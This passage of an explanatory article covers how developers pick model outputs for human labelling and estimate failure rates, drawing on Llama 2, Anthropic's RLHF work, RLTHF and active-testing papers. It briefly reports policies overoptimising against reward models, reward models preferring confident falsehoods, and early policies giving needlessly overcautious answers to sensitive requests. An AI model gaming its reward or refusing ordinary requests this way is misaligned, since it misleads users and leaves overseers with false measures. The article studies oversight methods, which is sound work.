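In a separate experiment, Bai and colleagues split their earlier human comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. They trained a policy against one model and used the other to check it. The two models' scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples, after which the checking model scored the policy lower than the other model did. Developers can therefore use disagreement between models trained on human labels as a sign that overoptimisation has begun. Bai and colleagues caution that both models may fail in the same way, in which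 case their scores would not diverge.

Meta collected far more labels for its Llama 2 chat models. *Llama 2* (2023) reports 14 weekly batches, which grew from 5,561 comparisons to 249,356 and totalled 1.4 million. More than half of them arrived in the last four weeks. Before each new round of training, Meta collected comparisons of the latest models' responses to keep the reward models accurate. The reward models and the policy both improved from batch to batch. However, Meta reports no comparison with the same number of labels on older responses, so its results don't show how much of the improvement came from labelling newer ones.

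Labellers in both projects wrote the prompts themselves. Meta asked them to begin with simple requests and move on to more complex ones as the models improved. It drew the two responses to each prompt from different versions of the model, with different amounts of randomness, to make the responses more diverse. These choices shaped what people labelled without using any score for disagreement or uncertainty. They are several years old and were made for models far weaker than those of 2026, so they are not a guide to what the companies do now.

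### People agree least on close comparisons

Uncertainty sampling selects the pairs whose outcome is hardest to predict, and people tend to disagree on those pairs. Agreement is modest even on ordinary pairs. Naru News' *What is a reward model in AI?* reports that InstructGPT's labellers agreed with each other about 73% of the time, the same rate at which Stiennon and colleagues agreed among themselves. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers on only about 63% of 320 comparisons.

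The Bradley–Terry formula predicts how quickly agreement between labellers falls as two responses get closer in quality. If each labeller independently picks the better response with probability p, two labellers agree with probability p² + (1 − p)².

| Difference in reward | One person picks the better response | Two people agree |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 95% | 91% |
| 2 | 88% | 79% |
| 1 | 73% | 61% |
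| 0.5 | 62% | 53% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |

Accuracy improves only slowly as more people label the same pair. When the difference is 0.5, a majority vote of five people picks the better response 72% of the time, slightly less often than one person does when the difference is 1. A developer who sends close pairs to labellers may therefore need five labels per pair to match the reliability of one label on a clearer pair.

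Real labels fit this pattern. Meta's labellers recorded how much better their preferred response was, and *Llama 2* reports the accuracy of Meta's separate helpfulness and safety reward models at each level of preference.

| Labeller's rating of the preferred response | Helpfulness model | Safety model |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
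| Negligibly better, or unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |

The low accuracy in the last row may be due to noisy labels rather than to reward models being bad at close comparisons. If the labels there are nearly random, even a perfect reward model would not do much better. *Llama 2* reports that people agreed more on distinct pairs than on similar ones, and argues that accuracy on the distinct pairs matters most for improving the policy.

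Drift makes close pairs more common. The share of pairs that Meta's labellers rated as negligibly different rose sharply over the 14 batches, because the newer models more often gave two good answers. Anthropic's reward model likewise did worst on responses from the newest policies, even though its training data included such responses. Label noise therefore tends to grow during training whichever selection rule a developer uses, and selecting close pairs increases it further.

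Some labelling errors don't depend on how close the two clips are in quality. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, however obvious the choice, so even a much better clip would lose one comparison in 20.

Anthropic left out any comparison in which the crowdworker gave the weakest available preference rating, which removed noise but wasted the labels. Meta kept weak preferences and trained its helpfulness model to put a larger gap between the scores of responses that labellers had rated as further apart. This raised average accuracy only from 62.5% to about 63%.

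The ratings could be more valuable for choosing what to label next, because they help explain why the reward model's prediction was close to 50%. If the labeller rates one response as significantly better, the model was probably missing something, and more pairs like it are worth labelling. If the labeller is unsure, more labels on similar pairs would probably be wasted.

### What labellers overlook

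Human labels can expose an error that all the reward models share, but only if the labellers notice it. Anthropic told its crowdworkers that lying isn't helpful, but did not expect them to do much fact-checking. Bai and colleagues report that the crowdworkers often preferred responses containing web links that didn't work, although anyone can test a link by clicking it.

The resulting reward model had a similar weakness. On a set of test comparisons, it was confidently wrong about three, and in each case the better response admitted ignorance while the worse one was polished but misleading. In the worst case, someone had asked how US presidential elections work. The reward model strongly preferred a detailed answer which claimed, among other errors, that there are 270 electors in all. (There are 538, and 270 is the number needed to win.)

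This resembles pair D in the earlier example, the confident falsehood in a familiar style. Anthropic's researchers wrote the false answer themselves, and Bai and colleagues note that it may differ from anything their models produced. The example therefore shows that such errors are possible, but not how common they are. A crowdworker who didn't look up the number of electors might well have chosen the same answer.

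Asking labellers an additional question can help identify failures that a preference between two responses doesn't record. For Meta's safety data, labellers wrote prompts meant to provoke unsafe answers, then recorded which response they preferred and whether each was safe. Both responses were unsafe in 35% of pairs, and both were safe in 47%.

When Meta used this information to train its safety model to also separate safe responses from unsafe ones, the share of unsafe responses the model caught at a fixed threshold rose from 73.0% to 90.4%. Its accuracy at predicting preferences barely changed, from 63.7% to 64.5%. Preference accuracy alone would therefore greatly understate how useful the extra question was to an overseer.

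Meta excluded pairs in which the labeller preferred an unsafe response to a safe one, because it assumed that people should prefer safer answers. This is reasonable for training data, but an overseer would want to read those pairs first, because they may contain unsafe answers that people find persuasive.

Anthropic's harmlessness data show the opposite problem, because labels that helped find failures were poor for training. Crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful answers and then chose the more harmful of two responses, which steered the conversation towards increasingly harmful behaviour. The reward model learned what to avoid, but its training data contained few thoughtful replies to harmful requests. Early policies trained on these labels gave the same exaggerated answers to anything sensitive, such as recommending therapy whenever a user expressed displeasure. Bai and colleagues recommend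 having people choose the better response instead.

Labellers may also use AI to do their work. *OpenAI Has Quality Raters, AI Trainers* (Schwartz, 2026) cites a 404 Media report that some of the people OpenAI employs to rate its models' outputs cheated by using AI. Labels made this way may repeat the reward model's mistakes, and the developer would count them as an independent check.

### Asking people to correct an AI's labels

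A developer can also let an AI label everything and pay people only to correct its labels. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach on two existing datasets: Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, and the Reddit summaries. Like AERO, the method divides the labels between people and a model, but it looks for pairs on which the AI's label seems wrong.

GPT-4o first labels every pair, and a reward model trains on those labels. For each pair, a program then computes

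r(response GPT-4o preferred) − r(other response)

If the result is large and positive, the reward model's scores match the label, so the program keeps the label. If it is strongly negative, the label conflicts with the pattern in the rest of the data, even though the reward model trained on that label. The program reverses these labels automatically. People label the doubtful pairs in between, starting with the most negative.

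Suppose four pairs have gaps of 4, 0.2, −1 and −5, and the program treats gaps above 3 or below −3 as clear. It keeps GPT-4o's label on the pair at 4 and reverses the label on the pair at −5. A person then labels the pair at −1, followed by the pair at 0.2 if the budget allows. The real method sets these limits by finding where the sorted gaps change sharply.

A new reward model then trains on the human labels and the AI labels that look reliable, and the process repeats. Test accuracy rose from 74.7% to 89.6% with human labels on 6% of the Anthropic dataset, and from 78.8% to 88.0% with human labels on 7% of the Reddit dataset. The same number of human labels on randomly chosen pairs raised accuracy much less. The gain per human label was 15.9 times as large with RLTHF on the Anthropic data and 5.3 times as large on the Reddit data.

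Selection doesn't explain all of that advantage. The method also repeats each human label several times in the training data and drops AI labels that look doubtful. The table shows accuracy after five rounds in a smaller test.

| Version | Anthropic data | Reddit data |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 87.7% | 83.7% |
| Selected human labels, without repeating them or dropping doubtful AI labels | 75.8% | 76.0% |
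| No human labels | 75.7% | 75.2% |

Without those two steps, well-chosen human labels gave almost no benefit, presumably because the AI's errors outnumbered the corrections. The random baseline used AI labels for every pair that people had not labelled, so it may have had the same problem, and the comparison may overstate how much the choice of pairs mattered.

The accuracy on the Anthropic data is also surprisingly high. Bai and colleagues' reward model reached at most 74% on held-out helpfulness comparisons, even though it was trained on far more human labels than RLTHF used. Labels as noisy as theirs should make 90% very hard to reach, so the two tests probably used different labels or different pairs. The human labels in *RLTHF* appear to come from existing datasets, so the experiment doesn't show how new labellers would cope with a stream of difficult pairs.

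The trained policies improved by less. Xu and colleagues used DPO to train a policy on each set of labels, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared each trained policy's answers with the starting policy's. On the Anthropic data, the win rate was 49.2% with GPT-4o's labels alone, 52.5% with human labels added for random pairs, 55.7% with human labels on every pair and 58.1% with RLTHF. The Reddit results followed the same order but were closer together, from 59.2% to 62.3%. They think RLTHF beat full human labelling because it removed noisy and biased labels.

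RLTHF would miss mistakes that GPT-4o and the reward model both make. Before the main process begins, people check a sample of the pairs on which the two agree most strongly, but the sample is less than 0.1% of the data, or fewer than 100 pairs out of 100,000. That is enough to discover that GPT-4o has misunderstood the task, but probably not enough to find a rare failure.

### Replacing crowdworkers with a few experts

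When labelling correctly requires specialist knowledge, a developer may prefer a few hundred expert labels to many thousands from crowdworkers. Google Research's *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* describes a test of this on two ad-safety tasks. The baseline models, with 1.8 billion and 3.25 billion parameters, trained on about 100,000 crowdsourced labels per task, about 95% of which marked the content as benign.

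With so few harmful examples, plain accuracy is misleading. A model that calls everything benign would be right 95% of the time. Google therefore measured agreement with experts by Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A model that labels everything benign has an expected agreement of 95%, the same as its observed agreement, so its kappa is zero. Google describes kappa values above 0.4 as generally acceptable and above 0.8 as exceptionally good.

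joejoe1313 (2025), in a summary with the same title as Google's post, reports that experts labelled only about 250 to 450 examples over five or six rounds. The selection focused on examples near the model's decision boundary, where it had trouble telling the categories apart. The larger model's agreement with experts rose by 55–65%. If its kappa had started at 0.35, for example, a 60% rise would bring it to 0.56.

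The experiment cut the number of labels by a factor of roughly 220 to 400. The 10,000-fold figure in the title is the largest reduction in Google's production systems. Selection probably helped, because a random sample of 450 examples would contain only about 22 harmful ones. But the experiment also replaced crowdworkers with experts, and better labels could account for some of the gain. Separating the two effects would require training a model on the same number of expert labels for randomly chosen examples.

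## Estimating how often a model fails from labels that were chosen

When a selection rule finds more failures than a random sample would, the failure rate among the labeled responses is higher than the policy's true failure rate. An overseer needs to know how often the current policy fails before deciding whether to keep training it or release it. Here, a label is a person's verdict on whether a single response failed, rather than a preference between two responses.

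### The bias and its correction

Suppose the current policy has generated 100,000 responses. An ensemble's predictions disagree strongly on 10,000 of them, and 30% of those fail. Of the other 90,000, 2% fail. That makes 3,000 + 1,800 = 4,800 failures, a true rate of 4.8%.

A developer can have 1,000 responses labelled, and picks 900 at random from the first group and 100 at random from the second. On average, labellers find 270 failures among the 900 and 2 among the 100, so the raw failure rate is 27.2%, nearly six times the true rate.

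The remedy is to weight each label by the inverse of the response's chance of selection. Skalnes and Oberst (2026), in *Fixed-Size Active Statistical Inference*, give the standard formula, the Horvitz–Thompson estimator:

(1/N) Σ yᵢ / πᵢ

N is the number of responses in the pool, and the sum runs over the labelled ones. The label yᵢ is 1 if response i failed and 0 if it did not, and πᵢ is the response's chance of selection. Each response in the first group had a 9% chance, so its label counts for about 11 responses, while each in the second had a 1 in 900 chance, so its label counts for 900. The 270 failures in the first group then count as 3,000 and the 2 in the second as 1,800, which brings the estimate back to 4.8%.

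The estimate is right on average, but any one estimate may be well off. One failure more or fewer among the 100 labels from the second group moves it by 0.9 percentage points, and about 13% of the time those labels include no failures. The standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the truth, is about 1.3 points. With 1,000 labels drawn at random from the whole pool, the standard error would be 0.7 points. The developer's 1,000 labels therefore measure the failure rate only as precisely as about 280 random ones would.

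### How far to favour the suspicious group

A less lopsided split does much better:

| Labels on the high-disagreement group | Raw failure rate | Standard error after weighting |
|---|---|---|
| 900 | 27.2% | 1.27 points |
| 500 | 16.0% | 0.60 points |
| 267 | 9.5% | 0.54 points |
| 100 | 4.8% | 0.62 points |
| 1,000 labels at random, ignoring the groups | 4.8% | 0.68 points |

The best split, 267 and 733, comes from Neyman allocation, a rule from survey statistics that assigns labels to each group in proportion to its size times the standard deviation of its outcomes. For a failure rate p, that standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). It is larger in the first group (0.46 against 0.14), but the second group gets most of the labels because it is nine times as large. A plain random sample would need about 1,550 labels to estimate the overall failure rate as precisely.

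In this example, choosing beats random sampling if the first group gets between about 74 and 625 of the 1,000 labels. The possible gain depends on how well disagreement separates failures from successes. If only 0.1% of the second group failed, the best split would need about 82% fewer labels than random sampling, compared with 35% here. If both groups failed equally often, favouring either would increase the error.

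### Responses that had no chance of selection

Most selection rules described so far take the highest-scoring candidates, and weighting cannot correct the resulting bias. If the developer labels the 1,000 responses with the most disagreement, each of them had a selection probability of 1 and every other response had a probability of 0. The formula then counts only the failures found among the labeled responses. If 300 of the 1,000 fail, the estimated failure rate is 0.3%, which leaves out the other 4,500 failures.

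Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, prove that this is exactly the bias that remains: the estimate falls short by whatever the excluded items contribute to the true rate. Their remedy is to give every item some chance. For example, the program can pick at random with a small probability ε and take the top-scoring item the rest of the time. They then weight the m-th of M labels by

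vₘ = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × [1/((N − m + 1) qₘ) − 1]

where qₘ is the chance that the item had of being picked at that turn. Under purely random selection, every weight is 1. The estimate is the average of weight times loss, where the loss is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise.

A small ε makes the estimate unbiased but imprecise. With ε = 0.1 and 1,000 labels from 100,000 responses, a top-scoring item gets a weight of about 0.01 and a randomly picked one about 9.9. The roughly 900 top-scoring labels together have less weight than a single random one, and the standard error is about 2.2 points. The 900–100 split was more precise because it sampled at random within the suspicious group, so those labels represented the whole group.

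Weights that improve measurement can harm training. Farquhar and colleagues found that the weights improved linear regression but made neural networks similar or slightly worse. Neural networks tend to overfit, which makes errors on the training data look too small, while active learning picks hard examples, which makes errors look too large. These biases partly cancel, so using weights to remove the bias from active learning leaves the bias from overfitting uncorrected. A developer can therefore train on the chosen labels without weights and apply the weights only when estimating a failure rate.

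### Active testing

In *Active Testing*, Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021) used these weights to evaluate a finished model with fewer labels. A second model, called a surrogate, predicts how likely the first is to be wrong on each item, and the method samples items in proportion to their expected loss. If the surrogate predicted the loss exactly, a single label would be enough, because loss divided by selection probability would be the same for every item.

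Active testing saved labels even though its surrogates were far from perfect. For classifiers on the standard image datasets Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, it needed about a quarter as many labels as random sampling to reach the same precision. On the harder CIFAR-100, it needed about half as many.

The choice of surrogate mattered a lot. When a classifier trained on only 250 images guided the sampling by its own uncertainty, the estimate was worse than with random sampling. A random forest, a much simpler model, worked best on that task, apparently because its mistakes differed from the classifier's. On CIFAR-100, the classifier's own uncertainty rarely flagged its confident errors, which contribute most to the loss, while an ensemble flagged most of them.

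Mutual information, the disagreement score that subtracts label noise, did worse than plain entropy in these tests. Errors caused by noise still count towards the error rate, so using a score that ignores noise puts too few labels on noisy items. Ignoring noise makes sense when training a model, so the best rule for training won't necessarily be the best for estimating an error rate.

### Active statistical inference

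An automatic judge can also supply provisional verdicts on every response, leaving people to correct them. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, estimate the average as

(1/N) Σ [f(xᵢ) + (yᵢ − f(xᵢ)) ξᵢ / πᵢ]

Here f(xᵢ) is the judge's verdict, yᵢ is the person's, and ξᵢ is 1 if a person labelled the response and 0 otherwise. The sum now covers the whole pool. The judge can be badly wrong without biasing the result, because the weighted corrections cancel its errors on average. The variance is

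(1/N) [Var(y) + E((y − f)² (1/π − 1))]

The second term is small if people check the responses that the judge gets wrong. The best probability of selecting a response is proportional to the square root of the judge's expected squared error on that response.

That term also shows how the method fails. Suppose the pool has 10,000 responses and the judge passes one that had a 1% chance of being selected for labeling. If a person labels it a failure, the estimate rises by 1 percentage point. If the judge's overconfidence had lowered that chance to 0.1%, the same label would raise the estimate by 10 points.

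Zrnic and Candès tested the method on a survey about US presidential candidates' messaging, using a model that predicted people's answers from their backgrounds. For approval of Joe Biden's messaging, the method needed over 85% fewer labels than a random sample without predictions, but only about 25% fewer than random sampling with the same predictions. For every 100 labels that a random sample without predictions would need, using the predictions saved roughly 80 and choosing whom to ask saved another 5. The choice mattered more on census data, where the method needed over 60% fewer labels than random sampling with the same predictions.

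When they trained the survey model on only 10 examples and never updated it, choosing by its uncertainty did worse than choosing at random. Retraining after every 100 new answers fixed this. They also recommend mixing the active rule with a uniform one,

(1 − τ) π + τ π_uniform

so that no response has a near-zero chance. When the model learns as labels arrive, they set τ to 0.5 by default, which spreads half of the expected budget evenly over the pool.

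Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, set the mixture from the data. They estimate the model's errors and choose the mixture that gives the lowest variance even if those estimates are somewhat wrong. One test used GPT-4o's labels and stated confidence to estimate quantities such as how many news headlines contained misinformation. Sampling by stated confidence often gave wide intervals because the model was overconfident. The mixture was essentially never worse than either rule alone, although its performance depends on how large an error it guards against.

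These methods flip a separate weighted coin to decide whether each response gets labeled, so the number of labels can exceed or fall short of the budget. With a budget of 1,000 labels and small selection probabilities, the number would usually be between about 940 and 1,060. Skalnes and Oberst show that redrawing until the sample has exactly the intended size never increases the estimate's variance in large samples, and reduces it when the predictions are badly calibrated. They also find that a simple random sample can be more accurate than both designs if a very bad predictor sets the probabilities.

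### Results on language models

*Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (Berrada, Kossen and colleagues, 2025) applied active testing to Llama 2 and Gemma 3 on text classification. The surrogate was a model with a few labelled examples in its prompt, and it was never updated. The median estimation error was 32% lower than with random sampling, and a 7-billion-parameter surrogate worked well even for testing a model ten times its size.

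One combination did poorly, and Berrada and colleagues traced this to a large number of wrong labels in the dataset. A correct answer with a wrong label looks like a confident failure, and the surrogate probably gave such items a low chance of being chosen and so a high weight. Human labellers who make mistakes could cause the same problem. Berrada and colleagues also offer a way to estimate the error from a single run, but its 95% intervals contained the true error only 88% of the time, so they are somewhat too narrow.

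Weighting individual items worked less well when models wrote out their answers. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, found that this method did not beat random sampling on any of four benchmarks, even with an uncertainty score based on the meaning of answers instead of their wording. They attribute this to the weights, which become very large when the surrogate is confident about a question that is hard for the tested model.

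Their own method resembles the two-group example. A smaller model answers each question ten times, and the program sorts questions into five groups by how much the answers differ in meaning. Each group gets labels in proportion to

(size of group) × (√(p(1 − p)) + 0.75)

where p is the average share of the ten answers that agree with the most common one. The program draws at random within each group. Across language and image benchmarks, this saved an average of 22.9% of labels compared with random sampling. The square root is never more than 0.5, so no group can receive labels at more than about 1.7 times the rate of another. The method that worked thus stays fairly close to random sampling.

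*Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (2025) combines a cheap rater with an expensive one and identifies three factors that determine whether this is worthwhile: how large the cheap rater's errors are, how much the expensive rater's ratings vary, and how unevenly the cheap rater's errors are spread. The third matters most for selection, because if the cheap rater is equally unreliable on all outputs, there is no reason to send the expensive rater some outputs rather than others.

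The number of labels can be cut further when the goal is only to find the best of several models, which is an easier problem. *Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations* (Durmazkeser, Okanovic and colleagues, 2026) always labels the question on which the leading candidates' answers differ most, and needed up to 81.8% fewer labels than the best alternative. *Which LLM to pick?* (Turrin, Okanovic and colleagues, 2026) handles questions that arrive one at a time and weights each label by the inverse of its probability of being chosen, but that probability is zero when all the candidates give the same answer. The ranking isn't affected, because a mistake that every model makes lowers all their scores equally, but an estimate of how often any of them fails would leave out every such mistake.

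### Reserving labels for random audits

Suppose that 200 of the 100,000 responses contain a confident falsehood in a familiar style, like pair D in the earlier example, and that no signal flags them. A random sample of 1,000 includes at least one with probability 1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 86%. If responses are selected only by disagreement, there is no reason to expect the selection to include any.

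Random labels put an upper bound on the failure rate even when they include no failures. If the failure rate is p, the probability of seeing no failures in n random labels is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops below 5% once p exceeds about 3/n. So if n random labels include no failures, the rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. For 1,000 labels the bound is 0.3%, which allows 300 failures in the pool. Finding no failures among 1,000 outputs chosen for high disagreement gives no such bound for the rest of the pool.

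A developer can both audit and target. In the table, 1,000 labels are divided between a random audit of the whole pool and the high-disagreement group, and the results are then weighted by group.

| Random labels | Targeted labels | Standard error of the failure rate | Chance that the audit finds one of the 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | No valid estimate | None |
| 100 | 900 | 1.34 points | 18% |
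| 200 | 800 | 0.95 points | 33% |
| 500 | 500 | 0.63 points | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.62 points | 86% |

The half-and-half split measures the failure rate about as well as a fully random sample, and people see about 174 failures instead of 48. Cutting the audit to a tenth of the budget doubles the error. These figures depend on the invented failure rates. A developer would not know the real rates in advance, but the audit helps to estimate them. If it shows that responses with high disagreement fail no more often than the others, the developer can stop favouring them.

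The main argument against audits is that they are inefficient for rare failures. To bound a failure rate at 1 in 10,000, humans would have to label about 30,000 randomly chosen outputs and find no failures. A deliberate search may find a failure much sooner, but it cannot show how common such failures are.

An audit also goes out of date as the policy drifts. The weights correct for which responses people saw, but the estimate still describes only the pool those responses came from. If a developer audits 200 responses a week for five weeks and a new kind of failure appears in the fifth, only the last 200 labels could include it. The bound for that week's policy is therefore 1.5%, not the 0.3% that all 1,000 labels would give.

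The bound covers only failures that labellers recognise. If they notice half of the confident falsehoods they read, finding no failures in 1,000 labels bounds the true rate at about 0.6%. If they notice none, because the answers look right and nobody checks the facts, the audit puts no bound on the rate.
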